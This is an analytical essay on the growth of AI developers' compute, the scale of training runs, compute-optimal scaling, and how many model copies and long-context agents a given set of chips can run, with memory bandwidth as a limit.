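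Anthropic's compute seems to be growing fastest. Epoch AI estimates that it rose 5.7-fold, from about 209,000 H100e at the end of 2024 to 1.19 million a year later, but the first number is based on Anthropic's spending and the second mainly on an OpenAI memo about Anthropic's power capacity. Anthropic's reported cloud spending grew only 2.7-fold from 2024 to 2025, which is consistent with the estimated rise in compute only if much of the growth came late in 2025 or Anthropic's chips became much cheaper.

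Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that compute spending was growing 4-fold a year at Anthropic and 3-fold at OpenAI. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and related infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

Compute can grow faster or slower than spending. Newer chips deliver more per dollar, but by May 2026 a shortage of compute had raised hourly chip rental prices about 30 percent that year. At prices 30 percent higher, a developer that spent four times as much would get 3.1 times the compute, and one that spent three times as much would get 2.3 times. The world total grew 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, so at those prices Anthropic's share would still rise and OpenAI's would fall slightly. Long-term contracts probably protect both companies from part of the increase.

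OpenAI's computing power has grown about fourfold a year, close to the growth rate of the largest training runs. A developer whose computing power grows that fast can enlarge its training runs at the same rate without giving them a larger share of its chips. This advantage ends once the leading developers hold most of the world's compute.

### Bigger sites, longer runs and lower precision

The chips in a training run constantly exchange data, which is easiest when they are close together. For years the main limit on the size of a run was how many chips researchers could use at once. OpenAI's 2018 analysis found that most results from 2012 to 2014 came from runs on one to eight graphics processors, and that large-scale results from 2014 to 2016 came from runs on 10 to 100.

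Developers can now build data centres for much larger runs. In August 2024 the largest single site was a Google data centre with 80,000 H100e. At the end of 2025 it was an Amazon site that serves Anthropic, with 470,000. It is now Colossus 2, with 1.5 million, so the largest site has grown nearly 19-fold in a little over two years. Meta expects its Hyperion site to reach 3.7 million H100e by January 2028. But the largest site's share of the world total has grown only modestly, from about 2 percent of the compute sold by September 2024 to perhaps 3 percent now.

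Longer runs have also contributed to the growth in training compute. AlexNet trained for less than a week, while Epoch AI takes 100 days as typical of the largest recent runs, based on models such as GPT-4 and Grok 3. In 2025, its central projection was that runs would lengthen by about 13 percent a year at first. Its low projection kept them at 100 days, because competition pushes developers to release models often. Its high projection had them lengthening by 31 percent a year before levelling off at around nine months. Epoch AI estimates that beyond this point a developer would get more for its money by starting later. Going from 100 days to nine months would give a one-time 2.7-fold increase in a run's compute.

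Lower precision is another gain that developers can't repeat indefinitely. A multiplication counts as one operation whether the numbers have 16 bits or 8, so a developer that switches to 8-bit arithmetic can double a run's FLOP without adding chips. Nesov infers that 8-bit training has become normal, partly from the design of Nvidia's Rubin chips, which are 4.4 times as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers. Earlier chips were only twice as fast with 8-bit numbers.

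Outsiders often can't tell whether a training run's speed comes from lower precision or higher utilisation, because an H100 training with 16-bit numbers at 50 percent utilisation does as many operations per second as one training with 8-bit numbers at 25 percent. Utilisation has probably contributed little to growth, since OpenAI already assumed 33 percent in 2018 and large runs now typically achieve 30 to 50 percent.

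### What a threefold larger run buys

A developer with three times the compute can train a larger model, train on more text, or do both. Compute-optimal scaling means choosing the split that gives the best model for a given amount of training compute. The usual rule is to keep the number of training tokens per parameter constant. Training compute is about 6 × parameters × tokens, so under this rule, tripling compute multiplies both parameters and tokens by √3, or about 1.7.

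The rule is often called Chinchilla scaling, after a language model that DeepMind introduced in 2022. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 per parameter, which took 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP. It performed better than DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, which had used slightly more compute but had 280 billion parameters, so it was trained on much less text relative to its size.

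The best ratio depends on the model's design. Drawing on published experiments, Nesov uses 40 tokens per parameter for a model that uses all its parameters for every token, and 120 tokens per active parameter for a mixture of experts with an eighth of its parameters active. At the second ratio,

active parameters = √(training compute / (6 × 120)).

A run of 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP then calls for 1.3 trillion active parameters and 160 trillion tokens. Tripling the compute raises these to 2.3 trillion parameters and 280 trillion tokens.

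That much text may not exist. Nesov assumes that developers have at most 200 trillion different tokens to train on, and the larger run would need 1.4 times that many. Nesov's rule splits the shortfall equally, making the model √1.4 ≈ 1.18 times larger than it would otherwise be and training on the data 1.18 times over. The result is about 2.8 trillion active parameters and 236 trillion tokens. Tripling the compute would then give about twice the parameters but only 1.5 times the training tokens, some of them repeats.

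A commenter on the post cited a newer scaling law, Farseer, to argue that the best number of tokens per parameter rises with compute. If so, developers should put more of any extra compute into data, and would run short of text sooner. Nesov replied that the Farseer experiments used at most 3 × 10^21 FLOP, about 400,000 times less than a run of 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP. The Chinchilla experiments were also far smaller than today's training runs, so neither rule has direct support at the sizes where developers would now apply it.

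Developers sometimes prefer a model smaller than the compute-optimal size, because it costs less to run and the same chips can run more copies of it. Nesov thinks GPT-4o was probably much smaller than its training compute would have allowed.

### Experiments and reinforcement learning

Developers use only a small part of their chips for a model's final training run. In 2025, OpenAI used about half of its compute to serve users and the other half for research and development, which includes training. In 2024 it used more than half for research and development, and Epoch AI estimates that most of that went to experiments and other research rather than final training runs. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on compute for research and development in 2025 and $2.7 billion on inference.

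These proportions provide a rough check on the estimates for 2026 models. Suppose half of OpenAI's 1.74 million H100e went to research and development at the end of 2025, and less than half of that to final runs. Final runs would then have had at most 435,000 H100e. In 90 days at 40 percent utilisation, those could perform about 1.4 × 10^27 FLOP with 16-bit arithmetic, or 2.7 × 10^27 with 8-bit. Nesov's figure of 1.3 × 10^27 is below both limits, but a run of 4.7 × 10^27 would have needed a much larger share of OpenAI's compute.

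Experiments help developers avoid wasting a large run. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI says companies are "throwing a lot of total compute at experiments" to find the best training methods. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, said a developer should be sure of its algorithms before it commits to a long run. xAI may have run into this problem with Grok 4. It trained the model on more data than any earlier model, but evaluators didn't find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Some observers suspect it lacked algorithmic improvements that other companies had found.

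Reinforcement learning takes up more of the same chips. After pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, the developer has it attempt tasks such as mathematics or programming problems, scores the results and adjusts the parameters to make successful attempts more likely. The model has to write each attempt before it can learn from it. By the two rules of thumb, writing takes 2 FLOP per active parameter for each token, and training on what was written takes another 6. The total is 8, compared with 6 for pretraining on existing text.

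A developer can also improve an old model with reinforcement learning instead of pretraining a larger one. Nesov believes OpenAI probably built o3 and later GPT-5.1 on the pretrained model behind GPT-4o, which dates from around the beginning of 2024. If this is right, OpenAI's products improved for well over a year without a larger pretraining run. The trend in the largest runs would miss much of that progress, and it also excludes experiments. A slowdown in the trend could therefore mean developers have found better uses for their chips, even while their total research compute keeps growing.

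### Models above a fixed threshold

As the largest runs grow, more models pass any fixed level of training compute. At fivefold growth a year, in 17 months the largest run will use 10 times as much compute as today's, and in 34 months 100 times as much. By then, developers with much smaller budgets can reach a threshold equal to today's largest run.

This has already largely happened to the European Union's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. In Epoch AI's table, GPT-4 was the first model above it, in March 2023. The table lists 4 models at or above the threshold by the end of 2023, 16 by the end of 2024 and 23 by September 2025. The slower increase in 2025 may only reflect missing estimates.

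Epoch AI's 2025 projections formalise this reasoning by first estimating the largest run in each future year from investment, price-performance and training duration. They then assume that the year's other notable models are distributed below it roughly as they have been since 2010, with a few near the top and many far below. In the central scenario, the number of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP rises from 10 at the start of 2026 to 80 at the start of 2028. The first models above 10^27 FLOP follow about a year after the first above 10^26, and there are more than 100 by 2030. The first model above 10^28 FLOP arrives in 2027, 2028 or 2029, depending on the scenario.

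Epoch AI's table includes only three models above 10^26 FLOP, compared with the 10 projected. The table ends a few months before the projection's date, and nondisclosure could also explain some of the difference, so this is a weak test of the projection.

When a compute threshold is close to the largest training run, the number of models above it depends mainly on how many developers can keep up with the leader. The scenarios differ widely on how many will, with 3, 11 or 56 models a year within a factor of ten of the largest run by 2030. Once the threshold is far below the largest run, the total number of notable models matters more. The central scenario has 162 notable models in 2030, when 10^26 FLOP is an average amount of training compute for such a model. The count keeps rising after that, but more slowly than the compute of the largest run, because it can't grow faster than developers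 release models.

A regulator that wanted to cover only models within a factor of ten of the largest would have to raise its threshold about fivefold every year. It would also need to know the size of the largest run, which developers now seldom disclose.

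## How compute turns into running copies of a model

The number of copies that a set of chips can run is the calculation the chips do each second divided by the calculation that one copy needs each second. Running a model takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter for each token, so

copies = inference FLOP/s × utilisation / (2 × active parameters × tokens per second per copy).

Inference FLOP/s is the combined peak speed of the chips that a developer assigns to running models. For example, 100,000 H100s have a peak of 10^20 FLOP/s and deliver 10^19 FLOP/s at 10 percent utilisation. DeepSeek's V4-Pro needs 9.8 × 10^10 FLOP per token, so a copy running at 10 tokens a second (about 450 words a minute) needs 9.8 × 10^11 FLOP/s. These chips could therefore run about 10 million copies.

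A copy's speed should include the tokens it reads as well as those it writes, because both pass through the model. A programming agent that reads nine tokens of code for each token it writes needs ten times as much compute as it would for the written tokens alone.

Some of these terms are much better known than others. Chip makers publish peak speeds, and anyone who uses a model can time how fast it writes. Outside estimates of a leading developer's chip count are usually accurate to within a factor of two. DeepSeek and Mistral publish their models' active parameter counts, but OpenAI hasn't published GPT-5's. Utilisation during inference is also mostly guesswork.

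Epoch AI applied this reasoning to GPT-5 in 2025. It estimated that OpenAI used about 480,000 H100e for inference, 44 percent of the company's total at the time. It put utilisation at 5 to 30 percent and GPT-5's active parameters at 50 to 300 billion. The table combines these ranges with the H100's 8-bit speed of 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s.

| Utilisation | Active parameters | Tokens per day | Copies at 10 tokens per second |
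|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 300 billion | 7 trillion | 8 million |
| 15% | 120 billion | 52 trillion | 60 million |
| 30% | 50 billion | 250 trillion | 290 million |

All three rows assume the same chips, but the highest count is 36 times the lowest. Epoch AI gives a narrower range of 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day, because the extremes are unlikely to occur together.

Usage gives a second estimate. Epoch AI put ChatGPT's output at about 4 billion messages a day and assumed an average of 4,000 tokens each, or 16 trillion tokens in total. Adding a quarter for developers who pay to use the model directly gives 20 trillion. Combining the two approaches, Epoch AI settled on a median of 19 trillion tokens a day, or 220 million a second. That is enough to run an average of 22 million copies over the day at 10 tokens a second each. The scale is plausible, since Google reported 980 trillion tokens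 a month in July 2025, more than 30 trillion a day.

### From a training cluster to running copies

For a model's own training cluster, the number of copies can be calculated without knowing the size of the model or the number of chips. Suppose a developer trains a model with N active parameters on D tokens in time T. Training takes 6 × N × D FLOP, so the cluster performs 6 × N × D / T FLOP/s. Generating a token takes 2 × N FLOP. At the same utilisation, the cluster can therefore generate

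(6 × N × D / T) / (2 × N) = 3 × D / T tokens per second.

N cancels because a larger model makes training and inference more expensive in the same proportion.

If the developer used 15 trillion tokens and 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, the cluster could generate

3 × (15 × 10^12) / (7.8 × 10^6) ≈ 5.8 million tokens per second,

which is 580,000 copies at 10 tokens a second. Nesov's estimate for the largest 2026 models, 160 trillion tokens in three months, gives about 6 million copies.

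These figures are too high, because chips generating text usually achieve lower utilisation than chips in training. During training, the chips process long passages at once. A model that writes has to finish each token before it can start the next, and the processors spend much of their time waiting for data from memory. The corrected formula is

copies = 3 × D / (T × tokens per second per copy) × inference utilisation / training utilisation.

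AI 2027 assumed an average utilization of 10 percent for the models OpenAI served to customers in 2024, on the grounds that requests are hard to group into efficient batches. If training ran at 40 percent, the 580,000 copies fall to 145,000 at 10 percent. Epoch AI's range of 5 to 30 percent gives between 72,000 and 430,000 copies.

Training a model with 16-bit numbers but running it with 8-bit numbers can offset part of this loss. The switch doubles the chips' peak speed, which raises the number of copies from 145,000 to 290,000.

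### Copies of a fixed model and of the newest model

A developer that triples its inference compute can run three times as many copies of the same model. If its compute triples every year for four years, it can run 3^4 = 81 times as many.

The newest model is usually larger, however, so each copy needs more compute to run. Under compute-optimal scaling, the number of active parameters grows with the square root of training compute. If training compute also triples each year, the newest model needs √3 ≈ 1.7 times as much compute per token as the previous year's. The number of copies then grows by a factor of 3/√3 ≈ 1.7 each year.

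| Year | Compute | Size of the newest model | Copies of the original model | Copies of the newest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | 1.7 | 3 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 9 | 3 | 9 | 3 |
| 3 | 27 | 5.2 | 27 | 5.2 |
| 4 | 81 | 9 | 81 | 9 |

A developer that could run 100,000 copies of a model at the start could run 8.1 million copies of the same model four years later, or 900,000 copies of its newest one. The larger figure matters for work that the old model already does well enough, and the smaller one for work that only the newest model can do. Both figures hold if algorithms, utilisation and the speed of each copy stay the same.

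The 3D/T formula gives the same answer. Compute-optimal scaling also multiplies training data by 9 over the four years, so if training always takes 90 days, the cluster can run 9 times as many copies of the model it has just trained.

Training runs and inference compute can grow at different rates. If inference compute grows by a factor of g a year and the training compute of the newest model by a factor of h, the number of copies of the newest model grows by a factor of g / √h a year. The world's compute grew 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while frontier training runs grew about fivefold a year from 2020 to 2025. If both rates continued, the number of copies of the newest model would grow only about 1.2-fold a year (2.6 / √5), less than doubling in four years, while the number of copies of a fixed model would grow 46-fold over the same four years. A developer whose compute grew fourfold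 a year, as OpenAI's did in 2024 and 2025, could run 1.8 times as many copies of its newest model each year.

Longer training runs reduce the number of copies a cluster can run, because they let a developer train a larger model on the same chips. If a developer doubles the length of its runs and splits the extra compute evenly between parameters and data, the cluster can run only 71 percent as many copies of the new model as of the old one.

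A shortage of training text has a similar effect. Under Nesov's assumptions about the supply, the next tripling of compute beyond the largest 2026 models would roughly double their parameters, so the number of copies of the newest model would grow 1.5-fold instead of 1.7-fold.

### Smaller models, longer thinking and faster copies

A developer that trains a model with a third of the parameters on three times the tokens uses the same training compute but can run three times as many copies. DeepSeek seems to have made this kind of choice with V4-Pro, which it trained on about 670 tokens per active parameter. Nesov considers 120 best for a model with an eighth of its parameters active. At that ratio, the same training compute would have trained a model with 116 billion active parameters instead of 49 billion, and the same chips would run fewer than half as many copies. V4-Pro is much sparser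 than the models Nesov's ratio is based on, so its best ratio is probably higher and the real difference smaller.

If a developer used all its added training compute for more data and kept its models the same size, the number of copies it could run of its newest model would triple every year, as it would for a fixed model. But if today's model was trained on 15 trillion tokens, its successor in four years would need 1,200 trillion, six times as much text as Nesov thinks exists. The successor would also be worse than a compute-optimal model trained with the same compute. Developers are more likely to enlarge their models, but more slowly than compute-optimal training would require. For example, if active parameters grow with the fourth root of training compute, a developer could run 27 times as many copies of its newest model after four years.

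For a sparse model, the formula uses only the active parameters, though the inactive ones still take up memory. Nesov's ratios are 40 training tokens per active parameter for a dense model, which uses all its parameters, and 120 for a sparse one. On those ratios, a sparse model should have about 1.7 times fewer active parameters than a dense one with the same training budget, so the same chips run 1.7 times as many copies. This gain happens only once, but if designers then keep the same degree of sparsity, the number of copies of the newest model again grows 1.7-fold a year.

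The number of copies is a poor measure of output when models start to think longer. A model that writes twice as many tokens before it answers uses the same FLOP per token, so the number of copies at 10 tokens a second doesn't change, but each copy finishes half as many tasks. Epoch AI reports that GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens on software tasks that take a person an hour. The tasks came from METR, which tests the abilities of AI models. The 580,000 copies in the earlier example could finish 5 million tasks of 100,000 tokens in a day, or 2.5 million if each task took 200,000.

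Longer thinking on each task can cancel the gains from more compute. If compute tripled every year while the tokens used per task doubled, a model that stayed the same would finish 1.5 times as many tasks each year. Each year's newest model would finish about 13 percent fewer tasks than the previous year's, unless it was capable enough to solve them with less thinking.

At 10 tokens a second, GPT-5 would need between 3 and 28 hours for one of METR's hour-long tasks, which is a good reason to run copies faster. By the formula, a developer that runs copies ten times as fast can run a tenth as many and produce the same total number of tokens. It could run 58,000 copies at 100 tokens a second instead of 580,000 at 10.

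Running copies faster reduces their number more than proportionally, because utilisation falls when each chip works on fewer streams at once. AI 2027 gives an example with 1,000 hypothetical inference chips, each with the computing power of 100 H100s, and a model of 10 trillion parameters. The chips could run 440,000 copies at 45 tokens a second or 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens a second. Each copy in the second arrangement is 30 times as fast, but total output is about one-fifteenth as large.

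The forecast derives these numbers from memory, and the larger one looks too high. Running 440,000 copies at that speed takes

440,000 × 45 × 2 × 10^13 ≈ 4 × 10^20 FLOP/s.

This is four times the chips' 16-bit peak. Even if 4-bit arithmetic were four times as fast, the chips would have to run at almost 100 percent utilisation. At 30 percent utilisation, they could run about 130,000 copies, and the faster arrangement would then reduce total output by a factor of 4 to 5.

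### Trading training compute for inference compute

A developer trains a model once but runs it every time someone uses it, so it can be worth using more compute in training to reduce the compute needed to run the model. Suppose that a model with N parameters trained on D tokens performs as well as one with half the parameters trained on 3D tokens. The smaller model takes 9 × N × D FLOP to train instead of 6 × N × D, but only N FLOP per generated token instead of 2 × N. The savings equal the extra training compute once the model has generated 3D tokens for users.

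For a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, inference will have used as much compute as training after 45 trillion tokens. At OpenAI's estimated 19 trillion tokens a day, that would take just over two days. If inference runs at a quarter of the utilisation of training, each FLOP takes four times as much chip time, and inference matches the chip time of training in about 14 hours. Developers therefore have a strong reason to train a model on more than the compute-optimal amount of data, but only if many people will use it.

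A developer can also make the opposite trade. Without training the model more, they can run it for longer on each question, or have it make several attempts and choose the best. This saves training compute but uses more compute for every answer.

The best split between training and inference compute depends on how much extra training compute is needed to make up for a cut in inference compute. Suppose a developer can always make up for halving inference compute by doubling training compute. If it uses 20 units for training and 80 for inference, it can switch to 40 and 40 and get the same performance with 80 units in total instead of 100. Any other split would need a higher total for that performance, so the best split is even. If halving inference compute instead required four times as much training compute, the total would be lowest when the developer used twice as much compute for inference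 as for training.

Nobody outside the companies knows how much extra training text makes up for a given reduction in model size, and the amount probably varies by task. A very small model won't match a large one however much text it trains on.

### How developers divide their chips

Developers' financial accounts provide the best evidence of how they actually split compute between research and inference. For Anthropic, Epoch AI used press reports of $4.5 billion in 2025 revenue and a 40 percent gross margin, which leaves 60 percent of revenue, or $2.7 billion, for inference. For the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, it used the documents they published before listing on the stock market. The OpenAI figures come from audited accounts. Zitron's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* lists what the company paid Microsoft for research and development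 and for "cost of revenue", the cost of providing its products.

| Company | Period | Research and development | Inference | Inference share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 40% |
| OpenAI (payments to Microsoft) | 2025 | $10.6 billion | $6.0 billion | 36% |
| MiniMax | January to September 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 21% |
| Z.ai | January to June 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 5% |

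OpenAI's row is the roughest match, because OpenAI also rents chips from other companies and the accounts don't show how much of each payment was for compute. Still, 36 percent is fairly close to the 44 percent in Epoch AI's chip estimate. Z.ai's share is low because the company had only $27 million in revenue in that half-year, and so presumably few paying users to serve.

The split between training and inference at OpenAI and Anthropic is fairly even, but this doesn't show that it is the best one. Much of the research budget pays for experiments whose results will go into later models. A company that expects several times as much demand next year also has reason to spend more on research now than its current users would justify.

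Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that final training runs made up 9.6 percent of research compute spending at OpenAI in 2024, 12.3 percent at Z.ai and 22.6 percent at MiniMax. They calculated the chip-hours for each released model from its training FLOP and an assumed utilisation, then priced each chip-hour at $1.50 to $3.00. The rest of the spending went to experiments, synthetic data (text that models generate for training other models), and models the companies never released.

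MiniMax's higher share is weak evidence that a company behind the frontier can skip many experiments by copying methods others have tested. Z.ai's share doesn't fit that idea, and about 40 percent of MiniMax's estimated training cost comes from one video model whose compute is very uncertain. Denain and Wu also point out that they measured dollars. Final runs keep chips busier than experiments do, so they account for a larger share of the FLOP than of the spending.

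AI 2027 gives a more detailed breakdown of OpenAI's compute in 2024, although its author calls that part of the forecast a best guess. It assigns 40 percent to training runs, 33 percent to serving customers, 20 percent to generating synthetic data, 4 percent to experiments, 2 percent to monitoring and 1 percent to AI systems that help with research. The 4 percent for experiments looks too low compared with Denain and Wu's finding, but part of the difference arises because AI 2027 counts large unreleased models as training runs rather than experiments.

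In this breakdown, serving customers, generating data, monitoring and helping with research all consist of running models, and together make up 56 percent of the total. Models also run during reinforcement learning to write attempts, which adds to that share. A company can therefore have many more copies running than one would estimate from its spending on serving customers.

These splits can also change quickly. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was 14 times as high as a year earlier, while its spending on compute and infrastructure was 3.8 times as high. If inference had still cost 60 percent of revenue, it would have cost $9.8 billion, more than the company spent on all its compute. Anthropic must have earned much more per dollar of inference than in 2025, so the 2025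 split is a poor guide to how it divides its chips now.

A developer's spending also leaves out copies that run on compute it doesn't pay for. Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models on its own cloud service, and before 2026 OpenAI did not pay for that compute and counted at most a fifth of the revenue, according to Epoch AI. Developers may not be able to move the chips running these copies to research, because the cloud company controls them.

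Moving chips from research to inference can increase the number of copies only once. If OpenAI had used all its chips for inference in 2025 instead of 44 percent of them, it could have run 2.3 times as many copies of GPT-5. That is less than the threefold increase from one year of compute growth, and OpenAI would have had no chips left to train a successor.

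## Why memory limits the number of agents

The formula for the number of copies is based on arithmetic and accounts for memory only through an assumed utilisation of 5 to 30 percent. This works reasonably well for short exchanges. An agent, however, is a copy that works through a long task with tools such as a code editor, and it builds up a long context as it works. Chips often run short of memory for these contexts well before they run short of FLOP/s.

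AI chips keep a model's parameters in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which sits next to the processor. The memory's capacity is the amount of data it can hold, and its bandwidth is the amount the processor can read from it each second. A chip's FLOP/s can increase without its memory capacity or bandwidth increasing.

### Parameters, batches and the key-value cache

To write a token, a chip has to read all the active parameters from memory. Take one of Nvidia's GB200 chips, which has 192 GB of memory, reads 8 TB a second and does about 5 × 10^15 FLOP/s with 8-bit numbers. Suppose it runs a dense model with 100 billion 8-bit parameters, which take up 100 GB. For a single user, each token takes

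- 100 GB / 8 TB/s = 12.5 milliseconds of reading
- (2 × 10^11) / (5 × 10^15) = 0.04 milliseconds of calculation.

The chip generates 80 tokens a second. Doubling its memory bandwidth would double that speed, but doubling its FLOP/s would barely change it because the processor is busy only 0.3 percent of the time.

Operators get more tokens from the chip by batching, which means generating the next token for many users at once. The chip still reads the parameters once per step but uses them for every user in the batch. With 100 users, each step takes 12.5 milliseconds of reading and 4 of calculation. The two can overlap, so the chip generates 8,000 tokens a second instead of 80 without slowing anyone's text. At about 310 users, calculation takes as long as reading, and larger batches slow each user down without increasing total output.

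Users can share one copy of the model's parameters, but each conversation needs its own key-value cache. This cache stores keys and values, the lists of numbers that the model computes for each earlier token and uses for attention, so that the chip doesn't have to recalculate them at every step. The cache grows with the context, and the chip has to read all of it to generate the next token.

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) calculates the cache size for Kimi K2.6, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The cache for a context of 8,000 tokens takes up about 280 MB, or about 35 KB per token, compared with about 4 bytes for the token's text. If the model in the example needs the same amount per token, the 92 GB left on the chip gives the following results.

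| Context (tokens) | Cache per agent | Agents that fit | Tokens per second, all agents | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 0.28 GB | 328 | 13,700 | 55% |
| 25,000 | 0.88 GB | 105 | 4,400 | 18% |
| 88,000 | 3.1 GB | 29 | 1,200 | 5% |
| 272,000 | 9.5 GB | 9 | 390 | 1.6% |

Reading the full memory takes 24 milliseconds, so each agent writes about 42 tokens a second in every row of the table. With 88,000 tokens of context, the chip runs about an eleventh as many agents as with 8,000, although the model and the FLOP/s are the same. The copies formula accounts for this drop only if the analyst lowers the utilisation from 55 to 5 percent.

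The example leaves out the arithmetic of attention and assumes memory delivers its full bandwidth. When Epoch AI fitted its own model to 111 benchmark runs, it found that chips achieved about 30 percent of their peak bandwidth and 65 percent of their peak FLOP/s. At 30 percent of peak bandwidth, the agents in the table would write only about 12 tokens a second.

Real agents have contexts this long. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro on AgentX* describes a benchmark that replays recorded coding sessions. The median input was 88,000 tokens, 10% of inputs were longer than 272,000, and 1% were longer than 675,000. Epoch AI had used 25,000 tokens as the average for coding agents in May 2026.

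### How operators save memory and bandwidth

Model designers can shrink the cache. Kimi K2.6 stores compressed keys and values, which makes attention take three to four times as much arithmetic when generating text. The tradeoff is worthwhile because the chip has spare arithmetic capacity.

Operators can also get several tokens from one reading of the parameters. In speculative decoding, a small model predicts the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in a single pass. Epoch AI estimates that this triples the speed at which a given batch generates tokens. It raises total output by a factor of only 1.6 to 2, because it doesn't speed up processing of the user's input.

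The chip's FLOP/s limits how fast a model reads a prompt, because the model can process all the prompt's tokens in parallel and so use one reading of the parameters for thousands of tokens. Generating output leaves the processor idle some of the time, so operators use that time to process other users' prompts.

An agent calls the model, runs a tool, adds the result to the conversation and calls the model again with the whole text. This would require a great deal of input processing if the chips had to start afresh at each step. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) reports that more than 95 percent of the input in its recorded sessions was already in the cache. For an input of 88,000 tokens, that leaves at most 4,400 to process. However, the operator has to keep the cache in memory while the agent waits for its tool.

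Epoch AI estimated what these techniques would allow on the GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025. These 3.4 million chips, installed in racks of 72, provided about 40 percent of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI assumed that they all ran Kimi K2.6 and that each user received at least 35 tokens a second. Dividing its results, in tokens per second, by 35 gives the number of copies.

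| Input for each 1,000 tokens of output | Output tokens per second | Copies at 35 tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion | 570 million |
| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion | 170 million |
| 128,000 tokens | 500 million | 14 million |

Making inputs 16 times as long cuts the number of copies by a factor of 40. The drop is this steep because Epoch AI assumed that the chips process every prompt from the beginning, and the computation needed for attention grows with the square of the prompt's length.

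The last row is therefore too low for agents that reuse their caches. Memory bandwidth limits how many of these agents a rack can run. At 35 tokens a second, each step can take 28.6 milliseconds, including 5 milliseconds of fixed delays in Epoch AI's fitted model. In the remaining time, a rack with a peak bandwidth of 576 TB/s can read about 4.1 TB at 30 percent efficiency. Kimi K2.6's parameters account for 0.5 TB of that, which leaves 3.6 TB, enough for 800 caches of 4.5 GB. All 48,000 racks could then run about 38 million agents, or more with speculative decoding. This is far below the 570 million copies that the same chips could run on short requests.

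### The Inference Performance Index

Memory also changes how newer chips compare with older ones. A GB300 has about 2.5 times the FLOP/s of an H200, which is a version of the H100 with better memory and the same arithmetic speed. SemiAnalysis' *GPU comparison* reports a much larger difference in measured output at three speeds of service.

| Speed for each user | GB300 (tokens per second per chip) | H200 (tokens per second per chip) | Ratio |
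|---|---|---|---|
| Slowest | 6,244 | 540 | 12 |
| Middle | 2,579 | 138 | 19 |
| Fastest | 669 | 40 | 17 |

The number of agents that a chip can serve depends partly on how it is connected to other chips. The 1.6 trillion parameters of DeepSeek's V4-Pro take up 800 GB at 4 bits each. On a server with eight 192 GB chips, they fill more than half of the memory and leave 92 GB per chip for caches. A rack that links 72 such chips can spread the parameters across all of them, which leaves about 180 GB per chip. Each chip also reads only 11 GB of parameters per step instead of 100 GB. This works only if the links are very fast, because the chips must exchange intermediate results for every token.

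Extra memory can help more than its size suggests. A GB300 has 288 GB, 50 percent more than a GB200, and on an eight-chip server that would double the room for V4-Pro's caches. SemiAnalysis measured up to 2.83 times as much output from a GB300 rack as from a GB200 rack running this model. That is a best case, and some of the gain may come from the GB300's 50 percent higher speed at 4-bit arithmetic. When SemiAnalysis tested the related B200 and B300 chips with recorded agent sessions, the B300's larger memory allowed more output, but output per dollar was about the same.

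Results also depend on how fast each agent has to run. A benchmark from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models and hardware, counts how many agents a system can sustain when each runs at 20, 60 or 180 tokens a second. NVIDIA reports that at the highest speed, GB300 racks sustain up to 20 times as many agents per megawatt as H200s, though this is the vendor's own best case. SemiAnalysis's comparison gives 10 to 15 times as many tokens per megawatt.

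*Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index, which compares chips by their memory and the communication between them as well as their FLOP/s. Epoch AI built the index because inference performance can improve much more from one chip to the next than the increase in FLOP/s would suggest, as Bogaart and colleagues explain.

Li used this index and chip sales to estimate that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. The number of agents that an average H100e could support therefore rose about 1.8-fold. The spread of newer chips probably explains most of this rise. If so, growth in capacity should slow once most chips are newer ones.

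A simple calculation illustrates the effect. Suppose a newer chip can run seven times as many agents per H100e as an older one, which is near the top of the range in SemiAnalysis's comparison. Suppose also that newer chips went from 25 to 55 percent of all compute during the year, which fits Epoch AI's estimate of 40 percent for GB200s and GB300s at the midpoint. Taking an older chip's capacity per H100e as 1, the average rises from

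0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 7 = 2.5 to 0.45 × 1 + 0.55 × 7 = 4.3.

That is a 1.7-fold increase, and with 2.6 times as much compute, total capacity grows about 4.5-fold. If newer chips reach 80 percent a year later, the average rises only 1.35-fold, so the same growth in compute increases capacity 3.5-fold. Once nearly all chips are the newer kind, capacity grows no faster than compute until another generation brings a similar improvement.

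### What growth in memory bandwidth implies

Epoch AI estimates that the total memory bandwidth of AI chips has grown 4.1-fold a year since 2022, compared with 3.4-fold for computing power. It multiplies the number of chips of each type shipped each quarter by the bandwidth of that type. The hardest part is separating H100s from H200s, because Nvidia reports their sales together. Epoch AI estimates the shift from H100s to H200s using a curve based on six public data points.

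Both rates include the surge in chip sales in 2023, so they are probably too high for a forecast. Bandwidth per FLOP/s, which compares the two, is more informative. It has risen about 1.2-fold a year, which makes chips better suited to agents with long contexts.

But the number of agents may not grow 4.1-fold a year. As bandwidth becomes less scarce, arithmetic becomes the limit more often, and in the long run the number of agents can grow only as fast as the slower-growing of the two. Epoch AI found that growth of 3.4 times a year described inference capacity well for a fixed model and context length, even when the context was long. Li's higher figure covers a single year in which buyers were switching to much better chips.

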